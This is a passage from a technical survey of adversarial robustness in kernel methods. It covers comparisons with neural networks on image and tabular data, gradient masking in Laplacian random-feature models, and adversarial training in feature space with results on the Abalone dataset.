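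### Kernel machines on real data

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel methods with neural networks on five image datasets: FashionMNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They fitted models with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels by ridge regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, and chose each model by its accuracy on clean validation data. Two attacks used gradients to change the image, limiting either the Euclidean size of the change or the change to each pixel, and the researchers reported the lower of the two accuracies. A third attack used only the model's outputs.

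Kernel methods mostly lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained on clean images as attacks grew stronger. When the adversary could change every pixel of a KMNIST image by 40 of its 255 brightness levels, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 28.0 percent for an adversarially trained convolutional network and 12.5 percent for Gaussian kernel ridge regression. The gap between the two Gaussian kernel methods shows that the kernel alone did not provide the robustness. Kernel logistic regression was more robust, but its accuracy on clean images was lower than that of nearly all the other models.

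The kernel methods' advantage was less consistent on harder images and on tabular data. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, a convolutional network resisted per-pixel attacks better than the kernel methods did. Yadav and colleagues also attacked three tabular datasets while keeping the altered records plausible. They conclude that kernel methods are more robust on two of the three. But on one of those two, a dataset of phishing websites, ordinary kernel ridge regression did no better than the network, and at the smallest attack budget it kept 31 percent accuracy while the network kept 42 percent. Only a variant that learns its features clearly beat the network on this dataset.

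One experiment tested regularization by varying the ridge penalty of a Laplacian kernel at a fixed length scale. Small and moderate penalties had little effect. Larger ones improved accuracy under strong attacks on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, and they gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. No single penalty was best across datasets and attack budgets. The small effect of moderate penalties resembles the noiseless linear results, and most labels in these datasets are probably correct.

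On SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, accuracy under attack fell as the researchers increased the kernel's smoothness, and a Laplacian kernel with a shorter length scale was often more robust. This is consistent with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which depends on the length of the weight vector as well as the kernel's smoothness, because a smoother kernel may need a much longer weight vector to fit the same labels.

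Yadav and colleagues also varied the number of random features from 10,000 to 60,000. With features that approximate the Gaussian kernel, accuracy rose on both clean and attacked images as the number grew. They say this casts doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's results hold in practice, and suggest that assuming equal variances made those results too pessimistic. But Yadav and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images, whereas Hassani and Javanmard trained regressions on attacked inputs, so the variances are not the only difference between the studies. Image classes are also not linear functions of the pixels, so more features can improve the fit. The experiment shows that adding features does not always reduce robustness, but it does not contradict the theorem.

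### When gradients mislead the attacker

Some models with random features for the Laplacian kernel seemed extremely robust because the gradient-based attacks failed. The next table gives accuracy in percent for models with 50,000 features. The Laplacian model was tested on KMNIST and the Gaussian model on FashionMNIST.

| Largest change per pixel | Laplacian, gradient attack | Laplacian, output-only attack | Gaussian, gradient attack | Gaussian, output-only attack |
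|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| 2/255 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 30.1 | 42.9 | 49.2 |
| 20/255 | 81.1 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 |

An attack that can use the model's gradients should do at least as much damage as one that sees only its outputs. This holds for the Gaussian model, but the output-only attack does more damage to the Laplacian model. At a budget of 20/255, the Laplacian model's measured accuracy is 81 percent under the gradient attack but falls below the 10 percent expected from guessing under the output-only attack.

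Yadav and colleagues attribute the failure to the frequencies of the features. Random features for the Laplacian kernel are waves whose frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some oscillate extremely fast. The slope at one point is then a poor guide to the effect of a larger move, as with $\sin(100x)$. The output-only attack estimates slopes from pairs of points a short distance apart, which averages out the fastest oscillations.

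They found no such reversal for the full kernel methods. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because both attacks could miss the worst perturbation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may make kernel methods look more robust than they are.

### Perturbing the features during training

For a nonlinear model, the worst change to an input generally has no closed form. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* avoids this problem by letting the adversary move the feature vector by up to ε in any direction during training. The model is linear in its features, so training minimizes the same loss as for a linear predictor, with features in place of inputs.

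Every move of the input also moves the features, so this loss is an upper bound on the loss under any input attack that moves the features by at most ε. The smoothness of the kernel determines which input attacks those are. With a length scale of 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound covers Euclidean attacks up to 0.1 for the Gaussian kernel, but only up to 0.005 for the Laplacian one. (The paper's table of these radii has ε where the formula needs ε², which overstates the radius for budgets below 1.)

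The algorithm repeatedly solves a kernel ridge regression in which example $i$, with residual $e_i$, has weight $1+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert/|e_i|$. The penalty is

$$\lambda = \varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|e_i| .$$

As in the linear case, noisier targets raise the penalty. Examples that the model already fits closely get a large weight. This helps explain why adversarial training can interpolate at small budgets, as it does for linear models below the threshold.

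With a budget proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the error on the training inputs is at most of order $\sigma R/\sqrt n$, where R is the length of the true function's weight vector. Kernel ridge regression achieves the same rate if its penalty depends on the ratio σ/R. If the ratio is unknown, its error bound is of order $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$, which is about ten times as large when σ is a tenth of R.

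The paper also tests the method under attack on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. It reports scores as $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Attack on every input, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
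| Feature attack, default budget | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean input attack | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

The default budget improved robustness without visibly reducing clean accuracy. The largest feature budget gave the best result under attacks on every input, but it reduced the clean score by a third. Training directly against Euclidean input attacks was hardly better than ridge regression, even under the kind of attack used in training. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* suggests that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. If so, the weak result of training against input attacks may be due to the solver, and a better solver could narrow the gap.
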